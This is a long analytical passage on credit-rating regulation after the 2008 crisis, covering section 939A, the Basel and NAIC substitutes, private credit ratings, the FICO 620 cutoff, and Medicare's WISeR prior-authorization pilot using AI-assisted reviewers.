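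On 22 July all public offerings of asset-backed securities stopped. Ford Motor Credit, the carmaker's lending business, had reportedly already pulled a sale of securities backed by car loans, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*. Late that day SEC staff sent the company a "no-action" letter, a statement that they would not recommend enforcement. The letter let all issuers of asset-backed securities, not just Ford, omit ratings from their prospectuses for six months. *Ford Prices ABS Amid Uncertainty*, from the same publication, records that Ford revived its sale and increased it from $1.08 billion to $1.387 billion.

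The agencies still refused to consent, and on 23 November the staff extended the relief "pending further notice". The staff explained in the SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010) that without it, issuers could not sell registered asset-backed securities. The repeal remained law, but issuers no longer had to include the rating in the prospectus, where investors had been able to read it before the repeal. Including it would have exposed the agencies to liability under Section 11.

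The relief was still in force in January 2022, when Americans for Financial Reform and nine other signatories, including Frank Partnoy, asked the SEC to withdraw it. In September 2025 the SEC began consulting on its rules for asset-backed securities. By then there had been no public offerings of RMBS since 2013 (SEC, 2025). Section 11 applies only to registered offerings, so withdrawing the letter would not make an agency liable under that section for a mortgage security that a bank sells privately.

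The agencies' refusal worked because the SEC's rules tied the offering to the rating. Bradshaw notes that the agencies had made a similar threat in 1977, when the SEC first considered expert liability. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office argued that the SEC should have given the market time to price the new liability, or recognised new agencies willing to accept it. Because the SEC retreated quickly, nobody knows whether one of the agencies would have given in for a higher fee.

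### Whether liability would make ratings better

Supporters of liability argue that it would give agencies a reason to check loan data and update weak models even when customers prefer lenient ratings. The agencies' lawyers replied that damages could be "crushing" and that agencies might stop rating some securities.

Both arguments can be right, depending on how well courts identify careless work. Suppose an agency rates a $1 billion deal and would owe $50 million if investors sued and won. For a sound deal with a 1% chance of that outcome, the expected cost is $500,000, or 0.05% of the deal, which the issuer could cover through a higher fee. For a poor deal with a 20% chance, the expected cost is $10 million, or 1% of the deal. The agency would probably refuse to rate the poor deal or demand safer terms, which is what supporters want. But courts can easily mistake bad luck for carelessness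 when judging ratings of highly rated debt. If they often did, the sound deal's chance might be 5% and its expected cost $2.5 million.

Bradshaw suggests that the agencies' refusal amounts to admitting that they sell regulatory licences rather than valuable information, since a firm confident in its ratings would not fear liability. This goes too far, because a careful forecaster could also refuse to insure a billion-dollar deal for a small fee, particularly if it had to prove its innocence. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office answers the agencies better by noting that companies made similar predictions of disaster about Section 11 in the 1930s, but investors won no substantial sum under it for thirty years.

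Liability could also make ratings too low. Investors sue when a highly rated bond defaults, but they have little reason to sue when a low-rated bond is repaid. An agency worried about lawsuits can protect itself by lowering all its ratings, without learning anything more about borrowers. Where rules depend on ratings, these lower ratings would raise some sound companies' borrowing costs and force some investors to sell good bonds.

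*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found signs of this by comparing corporate bond ratings before and after the Act. The agencies gave lower ratings after it passed and issued more false warnings, meaning speculative-grade ratings for companies that did not default within a year. Bond prices also reacted less to downgrades, which suggests that investors learned less from them. The study found no evidence that ratings had become more accurate.

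It attributes the changes to the agencies' efforts to protect their reputations. The changes were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share and Moody's and S&P therefore had more reputation to protect.

This is the best direct evidence that legal pressure can make rating agencies timid, but it is a limited test of liability. The Act changed many things at once, and the agencies' recent public disgrace might have made them cautious anyway. Expert liability under Section 11 never took effect in practice. The Act did make it easier to bring fraud suits against agencies, but investors still had to show that an agency had acted knowingly or recklessly, and Bradshaw reports that few sued. Another limitation is that the study covers company bonds, whose ratings had held up fairly well before the crisis. Lower ratings with no gain in accuracy are harmful in that market, whereas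 for mortgage securities in 2006, even indiscriminate caution would have moved ratings in the right direction.

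## Why ratings were hard to take out of the rules

The lawsuits cost the agencies money but left in place the laws that obliged investors to use their ratings. On 13 May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to stop banks choosing which agency rated their mortgage securities, and 61 to 38 to take ratings out of federal law. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in July, replaced the plan for choosing agencies with a study but kept the removal of ratings as section 939A.

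Section 939A gave each federal agency a year to find every reference to credit ratings in its rules. The agency then had to replace each reference with whatever standard of creditworthiness it thought appropriate. A companion section replaced references to ratings in several statutes, including the 1984 law that had defined "mortgage related" securities by their rating.

The SEC had already proposed removing most references to ratings from its own rules in 2008, and 79% of respondents opposed the change. But GlobalCapital's *SIFMA Backs SEC Rating Agency Move* reports that a task force of the main US securities industry association, wary at first, came to support an SEC proposal to drop virtually all references to NRSROs.

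Even critics of the agencies had reason to hesitate before taking ratings out of the rules. Coffee pointed out that competition can push money market funds to take too much risk in search of higher returns, so a regulator that stops using ratings needs another way to define which debt is too risky. He doubted that government officials could judge creditworthiness much better than the agencies had.

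### The tests that replaced ratings

Regulators took much longer than a year. The SEC removed ratings from one of its trading rules, Regulation M, only in 2023.

| Rule | Year of change | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which bonds a national bank may buy | 2012 | Investment-grade rating | The bank finds that default is unlikely and expects full, timely payment |
| Bank capital for securitisation tranches | 2013 | The tranche's rating | A formula based on the loans and the tranche's rank |
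| Brokers' haircuts | 2013 | Ratings from two NRSROs | The broker finds minimal credit risk, using written procedures |
| What a money market fund may buy | 2015 | High short-term rating | The fund's board finds minimal credit risk |
| Which bonds an underwriter may trade while selling them (Regulation M) | 2023 | Investment-grade rating | A model puts the chance of default within a year below 0.055% |

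Most of these rules still require safe debt, but the investor now decides what is safe. Ratings can inform that decision, and the SEC lists outside credit assessments, credit spreads and default statistics among the evidence a broker may use. The Comptroller's 1936 ruling had kept national banks from buying low-rated bonds, but a bank can now buy one if it can show examiners that the bond is sound. It also can't defend a bad purchase just by pointing to the bond's rating.

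The weakness of this approach is that the investor gains from finding less risk. A broker that finds minimal credit risk in $100 million of long-term corporate bonds can count them as $91 million of capital, but if it finds more risk, they count as $85 million. Examiners can review the broker's procedures, but they have the same shortage of time and expertise that led regulators to adopt ratings.

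The Regulation M test avoids this conflict by using a number from a statistical model, but one of the best-known suppliers of such models is a sister business of Moody's rating agency.

For securitisation tranches, bank regulators wrote a formula of their own. It starts with K, the capital a bank would need if it held the pool's loans directly, and adjusts it for W, the share of loans seriously behind on payments:

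adjusted requirement = (1 − W) × K + 0.5 × W

The formula then compares this adjusted figure with the protection beneath the tranche. The capital requirement falls quickly as the protection rises above that figure, down to a minimum of 1.6%. The table shows the result for a $100 million senior tranche with 20% of its pool ranked below it, where K is 8%.

| Loans seriously behind | Adjusted requirement | Capital for the tranche |
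|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | $1.6 million |
| 10% | 12.2% | $2.1 million |
| 20% | 16.4% | $6.6 million |
| 30% | 20.6% | $13.6 million |

A bank cannot shop for a better result from the formula, and the capital requirement rises as borrowers fall behind, without a downgrade. But a new pool has no late borrowers, so with K at 8%, any senior tranche with a little over 12% of protection gets the minimum requirement on the day of issue, however weak the borrowers are. The AAA tranches of GSAMP Trust 2006-NC2, the subprime deal that Ashcraft and Schuermann followed, had about 21% and would easily have qualified. The formula is much harsher on CDOs built from other tranches, where the agencies' models had failed worst.

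Corporate bonds needed no new formula because their flat 8% requirement did not depend on ratings. Under the standard rules, that requirement is still the same whether the borrower is strong or close to default.

### Why other countries kept ratings

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the large economies, published non-binding principles for reducing reliance on ratings in October 2010. They covered private practices as well as official rules, and asked banks and fund managers to make their own credit assessments. Four years later, an FSB review quoted in Mennillo and Sinclair's *A hard nut to crack* found that reliance persisted "particularly in private contracts, investment mandates, internal limits, and collateral agreements".

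The European Union put more effort into supervising the agencies. Since 2011 they have answered to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which registers them, inspects them and publishes statistics on how their ratings perform. After the euro area's debt crisis, the EU also limited unsolicited ratings of its member states to three a year and made agencies publish them on Fridays, after European markets close. The European Commission planned to remove references to ratings from EU law by 2020 if it could find alternatives, but EU bank capital rules still use ratings.

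Mennillo and Sinclair doubt that supervision of this kind would have prevented the crisis. Regulators already knew the three large agencies well, so registering them added little. Their conflicts of interest were also known, and disclosing a conflict does not remove it. Scoring their past accuracy is flawed too, because a rating, unlike a weather forecast, can affect what it predicts. If a downgrade raises the interest a government has to pay, the government becomes more likely to default, and the downgrade then looks like a good forecast.

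Supervisors also avoid judging the ratings themselves. A 2006 US law that the agencies had lobbied for forbids the SEC to "regulate the substance of credit ratings" or the methods behind them. European officials were also sceptical of vetting methods. A supervisor with these powers in 2006 might have caught the agency that, in Griffin and Tang's study, applied a looser AAA standard than it published, but could not have ordered an agency to assume a higher default correlation.

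The Basel Committee came closer to abandoning ratings. In December 2014 it proposed basing the capital that banks must hold against a company's debt on the company's revenue and borrowing, and the capital they must hold against another bank's debt on that bank's capital and bad loans. The market strongly opposed this, according to Mennillo and Sinclair. A year later the committee put ratings back into the proposal, and its final standard of December 2017 keeps them.

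| Company's rating | Capital for $100 million of its debt |
|---|---|
| AAA to AA- | $1.6 million |
| A grades | $4 million |
| BBB grades | $6 million |
| BB grades | $8 million |
| Lower | $12 million |

Banks must also assess the borrower themselves. If they find more risk than the rating implies, they have to hold more capital, but they can't use their own assessment to hold less. Because US law no longer allows the use of ratings, the committee wrote an alternative with only two levels for large companies. A bank holds $5.2 million if it judges the borrower to be investment grade and $8 million otherwise. Small downgrades matter far less under this alternative, but a bank needs the same capital for the safest company as for one just above junk.

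### What happened when insurers' regulators found a substitute

US insurance regulators began replacing ratings before the Dodd-Frank Act. In 2009 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the joint body of the state regulators, stopped using ratings to set how much capital insurers must hold against mortgage securities issued without government backing. It hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate losses on each home-loan security, and a year later hired BlackRock to do the same for commercial mortgage securities. Because the regulators chose and directed the modellers, insurers could not shop around for the lowest loss estimates.

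The new system also estimated how much each bond would lose, which was more useful than estimating its chance of full repayment. The NAIC compared its modellers' loss estimate with the bond's value in the insurer's accounts.

Suppose an insurer has written a $100 bond down to $70, and the bond's average repayment in the model is $72. Agencies rate the bond as junk, so under the old system the insurer needs a lot of capital against it. Under the new system it needs almost none, because it has already recorded a $30 loss, more than the expected $28. But the $72 is only an average, and the bond could have an 80% chance of repaying $80 and a 20% chance of repaying $40. If it repays $40, the insurer loses another $30, with less than $1 of capital set aside to cover it.

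Insurers hold capital to cover losses in bad outcomes, but Becker and Opp conclude in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking* that the new requirements were enough to absorb only expected losses, and that the new system treated many bonds as riskless. By 2012 insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for their mortgage securities, instead of the $19.36 billion the old system would have required.

Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, followed the effects for longer. They estimated the capital relief at over $18 billion when the reform took effect. By 2015, mortgage securities made up 40% of the high-yield assets in insurers' bond portfolios, mainly because insurers had become less likely to sell poorly rated securities they already owned.

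Becker and colleagues found evidence that insurers kept these securities because of the capital requirements, not simply because they expected prices to recover. They compared bonds on either side of the new system's thresholds. Such bonds are almost equally risky but need different amounts of capital, so a difference in how insurers treat them probably comes from the requirement. Another version of *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* reports that insurers short of capital were especially likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities, and that insurers crowded out other investors in new high-yield ones.

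Some of this was probably useful. Ellul and colleagues had found that forced sales by insurers pushed corporate bond prices well below the bonds' value, and a rule that let insurers keep their mortgage securities in 2009 spared them similar losses. Giving risky new securities the same treatment years later is harder to defend. None of these findings shows that the hired modellers forecast losses less accurately than the agencies had. The problem was how the NAIC converted a forecast into a capital requirement, and replacing the forecaster gave it an opportunity to rewrite that step in the insurers' favour.

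### Attempts to change who pays

In May 2010 the Senate also voted for an amendment by Al Franken, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, that would have created a board under the SEC to assign a rating agency to each new structured security. The issuer would still pay for the rating and could buy others, but an agency could no longer win a bank's next deal by rating the current one favorably.

An agency guaranteed work by the board would have little reason to do it well. The board could give more deals to the more accurate agencies, but defaults among highly rated debts are so rare that it might take a decade or more to identify them. Investors might also take the board's choice of an agency as an official endorsement. Coffee preferred to let investors choose the agency and make the issuer pay.

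The final Act asked the SEC to study the question and set up the assignment system unless it found something better. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists a December 2012 report to Congress on assigned ratings and nothing on the subject since. The SEC held a public discussion in 2013 but never created the board.

Under a more modest reform that took effect in June 2010, a bank that hires an agency to rate a structured security must give the same information to any other NRSRO that asks. The SEC hoped that rivals would publish unrequested ratings and expose inflated ones. Few did, because nobody was paying them to, and a rival that criticised a bank's deal risked losing that bank as a customer.

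Agencies paid by investors still face the problem that ended the old business model, which is that subscribers can share ratings with non-subscribers. In 2013 the SEC barred the best known of these agencies, Egan-Jones, from rating asset-backed and government securities as an NRSRO for at least 18 months, over misstatements in its application. On 12 August 2026 the SEC declined a new application to cover those two classes, according to Egan-Jones (2026). The firm's chief executive said it had sought "the two additional licenses at the request of clients".

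European politicians considered creating a public rating agency instead. According to Mennillo and Sinclair, the European Commission estimated that it would cost €300 million to €500 million over five years, and worried that investors would not trust an agency to rate the governments that funded it.

### Ratings in 2025 and 2026

These reforms had little effect on the large agencies' market share. S&P, Moody's and Fitch had issued 96% of all NRSRO ratings in the SEC's 2012 report, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P, Moody's and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market* (2012). At the end of 2025, they still accounted for 92.9% of the ten NRSROs' outstanding ratings, according to SEC figures.

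The three large agencies hold a similar position in Europe. They earned about 92% of the industry's EU revenue in ESMA's 2025 calculation, and their combined UK share was also about 92% in 2024, based on figures in the FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024*. In the EU, an issuer that hires two or more agencies must consider appointing one with no more than 10% of the market, but ESMA explains that the issuer can document its decision not to appoint one.

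Smaller agencies have grown fastest in private credit, loans that investment firms arrange directly with borrowers, outside the public bond markets. An agency can rate such a loan in a private letter to the borrower and a few investors, who may not publish it. *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025), from the securitisation trade body SFA, describes these letters as critical for calculating how much capital an insurer needs. Section 939A binds only federal agencies, so state insurance regulators were free to keep using ratings for everything except the mortgage securities they had already moved to the new system.

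The economists Li, Oh and Ricciardi found that insurers' use of private ratings has grown tenfold since 2018, the Financial Times reported in *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?*. Privately rated assets now make up 12% of US life insurers' portfolios. The share is higher at some insurers owned by private equity firms, such as Apollo's Athene (24%) and Blackstone's Everlake (36%). Using a broader measure that includes assets without a market price, Moody's counted $807 billion at the end of 2025, a fifth of US insurers' holdings, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Insurance companies use rate shopping to boost returns from private credit* (2026).

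Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, published *The transformation of the life insurance industry* (Aquilina, Garavito and colleagues, 2025). According to *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings* (2025), the paper warned that small rating agencies may face commercial pressure to give favourable ratings, and that insurers might have to sell hard-to-value assets into a falling market. The press attributed the warning to the BIS, but the paper gives only its authors' views.

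The NAIC's analysts compared private ratings with their own assessments of the same investments and found that the ratings from smaller agencies were notably higher on average. KBRA, one of those agencies, called the research statistically unsound, and its *Private and Public Ratings* maintains that the agency applies the same methods and controls to private ratings as to public ones. The NAIC's analysts might also be too strict. Outsiders can't settle the argument because they can't see the ratings, and few of these loans have been through a long recession.

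The missing capital looks small so far. Li, Oh and Ricciardi estimate that closing the gap between private and public ratings would raise insurers' capital charges by $4.5 billion a year, according to Traders Union's *U.S. insurers face scrutiny over private credit ratings use*. That is about 0.1% of the $4 trillion that Moody's says insurers hold. But the privately rated assets are concentrated in a few firms, as mortgage CDOs were.

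Regulators have started to respond. In 2024 the NAIC adopted a procedure that lets its analysts challenge a rating that seems at least three notches too high. In June 2026 it was examining the ratings of debt that pays for data centres (Lucas, 2026, *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure*). In September it turned to insurers' $1.2 trillion of private credit, with new checks on ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance (Rodriguez, 2026, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*). That month it also defended its supervision in a reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren (Claims Journal, 2026, *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*).

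Some of the new products resemble the securities of the 2000s. An insurer that buys a share of a private credit fund normally has to hold a lot of capital against it, because the share counts as equity. If a "rated note feeder" buys the share instead and issues mostly rated notes against it, the insurer can hold those notes as bonds, even though the underlying loans are the same. *Life insurers’ fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Moody's warned in October 2026 that these structures reduce the capital insurers need but carry untested credit risk. Moody's competes with the agencies that rate much of this debt, so it has an interest in the warning, as it did when McGuire gave a similar warning in 1995.

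### Competing explanations

Partnoy's theory of the regulatory licence fits private credit well. A private letter rating cannot reassure the wider market, which never sees it. The insurer may learn something from it, but a large insurer can analyse a loan itself, so much of the rating's value must come from the capital rule. It also makes sense that smaller agencies did well in this market, since their ratings count under the rule and the insurer does not need a well-known agency to persuade anyone else.

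The theory explains corporate bonds less well. Federal regulators removed most of their rating-based rules years ago, yet the three large agencies kept nearly all of that business. Private contracts are part of the reason. Open Banker, an opinion newsletter, says that many investment mandates require a rating from S&P or Moody's specifically, and that some bond indexes don't count smaller agencies' ratings. S&P owns one of those indexes. A fund that tracks such an index has little use for a smaller agency's rating, so a company that wants the fund's money has little reason to buy one. KBRA, which competes with the large agencies and so has an interest in the matter, makes the same complaint.

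Congress can't easily change private contracts that refer to ratings, and an individual investor gains little by changing her own. If a pension fund deletes ratings from its mandate, its trustees need another way to check on their manager and may have to explain themselves if an unrated bond defaults. Flandreau and Sławatyniec found that ratings gave similar legal protection in court cases from before 1931.

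Cost is another obstacle, because ratings are free to investors and any replacement has to compete with that. Large banks can build their own models, but a small pension fund cannot analyse hundreds of borrowers. Coffee compares investors analysing a CDO themselves to do-it-yourself brain surgery. The usual alternatives are only partial solutions. The country risk grades published by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, don't cover companies. Credit spreads have the same drawbacks as the market prices that the Comptroller turned away from in 1931.

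Mennillo and Sinclair think all of this misses the main source of the agencies' power. They argue that investors used ratings before regulators did, and that the Basel Committee justified its own use of ratings by pointing to market practice. Like Coffee, they note that the newer NRSROs won little business after getting the licence. In their view, ratings matter because people accept a few firms as authorities on credit, and letter grades add to that authority by making judgments look like measurements.

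On this view, having many equal agencies would defeat the purpose of ratings, because investors want one shared answer. More official supervision could make matters worse by leading investors to think that somebody has checked the ratings. Mennillo and Sinclair call this idea the regulatory licence "reversed", but they regard it as another theory that overstates how much of the agencies' authority comes from regulation.

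Mennillo and Sinclair propose a test of the licence theory. If markets keep using ratings after every rule has dropped them, the theory is wrong, at least in principle. Nobody has run this test, because insurance rules and most countries' bank rules still use ratings. Mennillo and Sinclair also accept that decades of official use strengthened habits that could outlast the rules. The American corporate bond market comes closest to these conditions, and the large agencies have hardly lost ground there. Private credit is a problem for their account, because insurers in that market have turned to agencies with much less authority, whose ratings still reduce the capital insurers need.

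## Where rules and procedures already rely on AI scores and recommendations

American mortgage rules have relied on credit scores since the mid-1990s, much as bank rules relied on bond ratings. Statistical models calculate these scores from people's borrowing histories. Since January 2026, Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, has also tied some payments to reviews by companies that use AI. In both cases, one firm supplies an assessment and someone else formally makes the decision.

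Rules differ in how much freedom they leave the decision-maker. Some make the output a permitted input, which she may consult or ignore, as bank examiners could when they began looking at bond ratings in 1930. Stricter rules make the output a default, which she can depart from only by giving reasons or doing extra work. The strictest set a threshold that decides the matter whatever she thinks, as the 1936 ban on speculative bonds did.

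### The 620 line

The most widely used credit score, FICO, comes from software that the Fair Isaac Corporation licenses to three credit bureaus, which sell the scores to lenders. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800, and a higher score means a safer borrower. As Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007) explain in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, the score ranks people by their chance of a credit problem in the next two years, from one missed payment to bankruptcy. It doesn't include income or assets. Mortgages last much longer than two years, and researchers at Freddie Mac found that the score's predictive power was about a quarter lower over three to five years.

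In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wrote a credit score of 620 into their guidelines for lenders. Freddie Mac put borrowers below 620 in a "Cautious Review Category" and treated such a score as a strong sign of unacceptable credit. The score set the default decision, but a lender could still approve the borrower after looking more closely at her finances.

The private market then adopted the same number. Keys and colleagues surveyed the lending criteria of several of the largest subprime lenders and found that nearly all used 620. Fitch and S&P also used it when estimating how many loans behind a subprime security would default, so their ratings of those securities depended partly on another firm's score.

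### What happened on either side of it

Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 are almost equally risky, and about as many people have one score as the other. If lenders treated them alike, the number of loans and the default rate would change smoothly across scores. A sudden jump at 620 means that lenders or investors treated loans on either side of that score differently.

Keys and colleagues looked for such jumps in more than a million subprime home-purchase loans made between 2001 and 2006. They found another cutoff, at 600, for borrowers who fully documented their income and assets.

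| Type of loan | Cutoff | Loans just above the cutoff | Defaults just above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low documentation | 620 | About 110% more than just below | 10% to 25% higher |
| Full documentation | 600 | About twice as many as just below | No significant difference |

Low-documentation borrowers with credit scores just above 620 defaulted more often than those just below, although their higher scores should have made them very slightly safer. The difference was between half a percentage point and one point, compared with an overall default rate of about 5% within two years for low-documentation loans. Interest rates, the size of loans relative to house values, and average incomes in the borrowers' neighbourhoods did not jump at 620, so they cannot explain the difference.

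Keys and colleagues blame securitisation. If investors bought loans to borrowers with credit scores above 620 more readily, lenders had less reason to check details about those borrowers that investors would not see. This would also explain the result for full-documentation loans, where most of the useful information was already in the file.

Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, argue that the guidelines themselves were the cause. The main data set Keys and colleagues used contained only securitised loans, so it could not show whether loans above 620 were more likely to be sold. Using data that included loans the lenders had kept, Bubb and Kaufman found that the number of loans and the default rate jumped at 620 and again at 660, but the share of loans sold to investors did not. The jumps continued in 2008 and 2009, after the private market for mortgage securities had shut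 down.

Keys and colleagues draw a second piece of evidence from Georgia and New Jersey, which both passed strict lending laws. The rating agencies became reluctant to rate pools containing loans from Georgia. The jumps at 620 shrank while the laws were in force and came back after the states relaxed them. Bubb and Kaufman reply that the laws also restricted risky lending directly and had no measurable effect on the share of loans securitised. Keys and colleagues object that Bubb and Kaufman mixed two separate markets, one for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and one for loans sold to private investors. But 18% of the loans in one of Bubb and Kaufman's samples had belonged to both kinds of owner at different times.

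Bubb and Kaufman make the better case about the cause, since securitisation can hardly explain a change in screening at a score where the rate of securitisation did not change. Both sides agree that lenders checked borrowers less carefully above 620. On Bubb and Kaufman's account, this was partly intended, because checking costs money and the guidelines told lenders to focus it on riskier applicants. Lenders may have accepted a few more defaults just above 620 to save that money. Their account also implies that the written guideline had more influence, because lenders followed it even for loans they kept.

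### Fannie Mae's own model

By 2025, Desktop Underwriter, the software that tells lenders whether Fannie Mae will buy a loan, required a credit score of at least 620. National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update* quotes the rule, which applied to a single borrower's score or to the average score of joint borrowers. Fannie Mae removed the requirement in mid-November 2025.

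The software now applies a minimum standard from Fannie Mae's own risk model. According to Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates*, the model uses the borrower's credit history directly instead of credit scores. It also uses the borrower's savings and debts, the property and the purpose of the loan. Fannie Mae expected the change to have a "negligible impact" on the number of approvals. If that proves right, the change mainly replaced one supplier's threshold with another's.

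The software's recommendation is a default that a lender can set aside by assessing the loan by hand. But Fannie Mae's *VantageScore 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (2026) states that loans assessed by hand must still use the older Classic FICO score and meet a minimum, so the score remains a threshold that the lender cannot override.

Fannie Mae takes on the risk of the loans it buys, so it has a reason to keep its model accurate that the rating agencies lacked. The credit bureaus don't take on that risk, and they sell their scores to lenders, who benefit from a high score when they want to sell a loan. But the bureaus apply a fixed formula to every borrower, so a lender can't negotiate over a particular score as a bank could over a tranche's rating.

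Lenders have recently gained some choice of formula. In July 2025 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac announced that lenders could use a rival score, VantageScore 4.0, in place of Classic FICO, and a limited group of lenders tried it first. FHFA's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026), from the companies' regulator, says the change gives them their first new mortgage score models in decades and should reduce costs after years of rising prices. In the same announcement, HUD said that its Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, would accept both VantageScore 4.0 and a newer FICO model, FICO 10T. On 9 September 2026 Fannie Mae opened VantageScore 4.0 to all its lenders, but it was not yet accepting FICO 10T.

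A lender can now choose the more favourable of two scores for a loan, which resembles ratings shopping. Fannie Mae limits this by requiring the same scoring model for every borrower on a loan and, if the lender chooses VantageScore, a score from all three bureaus. It has also published separate pricing for VantageScore loans, so it could charge more if the new scores turned out to understate risk. Because Desktop Underwriter no longer has a minimum score, a few extra points on a loan assessed through it can change the loan's price but not whether Fannie Mae will buy it.

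### Medicare's AI reviewers

Traditional Medicare has seldom required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. On 1 January 2026 it began a six-year pilot of prior approval, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators.

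For a pilot program, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, hired six private companies to review prior authorization requests with the help of AI. According to the notice that set up the pilot, CMS's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), some private insurers using similar technology had reported almost instant approvals when the coverage criteria were very clear.

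For each request, the company issues either a "provisional affirmation" or a "non-affirmation". The contractors that process Medicare claims still formally decide whether to pay, but under the notice they must deny any claim that follows a non-affirmation and must generally pay one that follows an affirmation. A doctor can treat the patient without making a request, but the same company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it, and the claims contractor must follow that decision too.

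The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the notice in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid* (2026). It found that the notice transfers the power to decide to the AI-using companies, because the claims contractors are "bound by the determinations" of those companies. The health department, which includes CMS, had argued that the notice was only guidance and left Medicare's coverage criteria unchanged. GAO answered that changing who applies the criteria can change the result. It concluded that the department should have sent the notice to Congress before it took effect.

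The department's argument resembles Comptroller O'Connor's in 1936, when he denied that his ruling delegated any responsibility to the rating services. GAO instead looked at whether a contractor could do anything if it disagreed with a company, and found that it could not.

The AI has less formal power inside the companies. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to review every non-affirmation and confirm that the request fails Medicare's criteria. The clinician may use the software's recommendation but can reject it. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often clinicians do so. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot, points out that little is public about the AI systems and that research has found AI recommendations often sway the people who review them.

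CMS's list of safeguards does not include clinician review of approved requests. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready.

### Paying for denials

Medicare pays its claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, but the WISeR companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves. They can therefore earn a fee only when they turn down a request. To set the fee for a request made in advance, CMS starts with Medicare's average spending on the procedure in that region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the quality of the company's work. According to the records EFF obtained, a low quality score reduces the fee by only 5% to 10%.

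Suppose a denial earns $500 before the quality adjustment. A careful company denies 100 requests, all correctly, and earns $50,000. A harsher company denies 200, has 60 of them overturned, and loses 10% of its fees for poor quality. It earns $450 for each of the remaining 140 denials, or $63,000.

The harsher company would have to spend some of that extra $13,000 on handling disputes. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician, at the company's expense. The company can earn only one fee per patient for each procedure, however many times it denies the request, and nothing if a resubmission or appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot. Losing the contract is a much bigger threat than losing a tenth of the fees. But most of the other safeguards depend on a doctor or patient contesting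 the decision, and the company still earns its fee for a mistaken denial that nobody contests.

Like the rating agencies, the WISeR companies earn more from one answer than from the other, but their incentive pushes errors in the opposite direction. The banks that paid rating agencies wanted generous grades, whereas CMS pays the WISeR companies when they are strict.

### The first months of the pilot

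The records EFF obtained show that two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. Companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request was pending for 83 days.

Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that CMS sent letters to four of the six companies between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable denials. The New Jersey company had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter. CMS told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. Two companies replied in writing and mostly blamed a rushed start. A survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to receive within about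 two weeks.

In Texas, the companies' reviews initially approved only 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis cited in EFF's lawsuit and summarised by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM). If both figures cover the same requests, people reversed more than half of the initial refusals. That would mean that the human check was substantive and that the first-stage results were a poor guide to the final decision.

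The 92% national approval rate for requests to private Medicare plans is a weak comparison because CMS chose the WISeR procedures partly for their record of waste. A high denial rate could reflect bad decisions or many unnecessary procedures. Independent doctors would need to review a sample of the denied requests to tell which. Hanson notes that CMS's letters do not show whether patients missed care they needed, although several doctors told CMS that delays had left patients in pain.

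In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, KFF expects the pilot to have a modest effect in its first year because the procedures account for a small share of Medicare spending and relatively few patients use them. CMS has also postponed the pilot for two of the procedures, including deep brain stimulation, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

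In July 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot a month earlier, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December.

### How close these cases come to ratings in 2007

| Output | Who receives it | Force | How she can depart from it |
|---|---|---|---|
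| AI recommendation to deny a WISeR request | The company's clinician | Permitted input | Reach her own decision |
| FICO score below 620 in the 1990s guidelines | Mortgage lender | Default | Examine the borrower more closely |
| Desktop Underwriter's recommendation | Mortgage lender | Default | Assess the loan by hand |
| Minimum FICO score for loans assessed by hand | Mortgage lender | Threshold | She cannot |
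| A WISeR company's decision | Medicare's claims contractor | Threshold | She cannot, though the doctor can resubmit or appeal |

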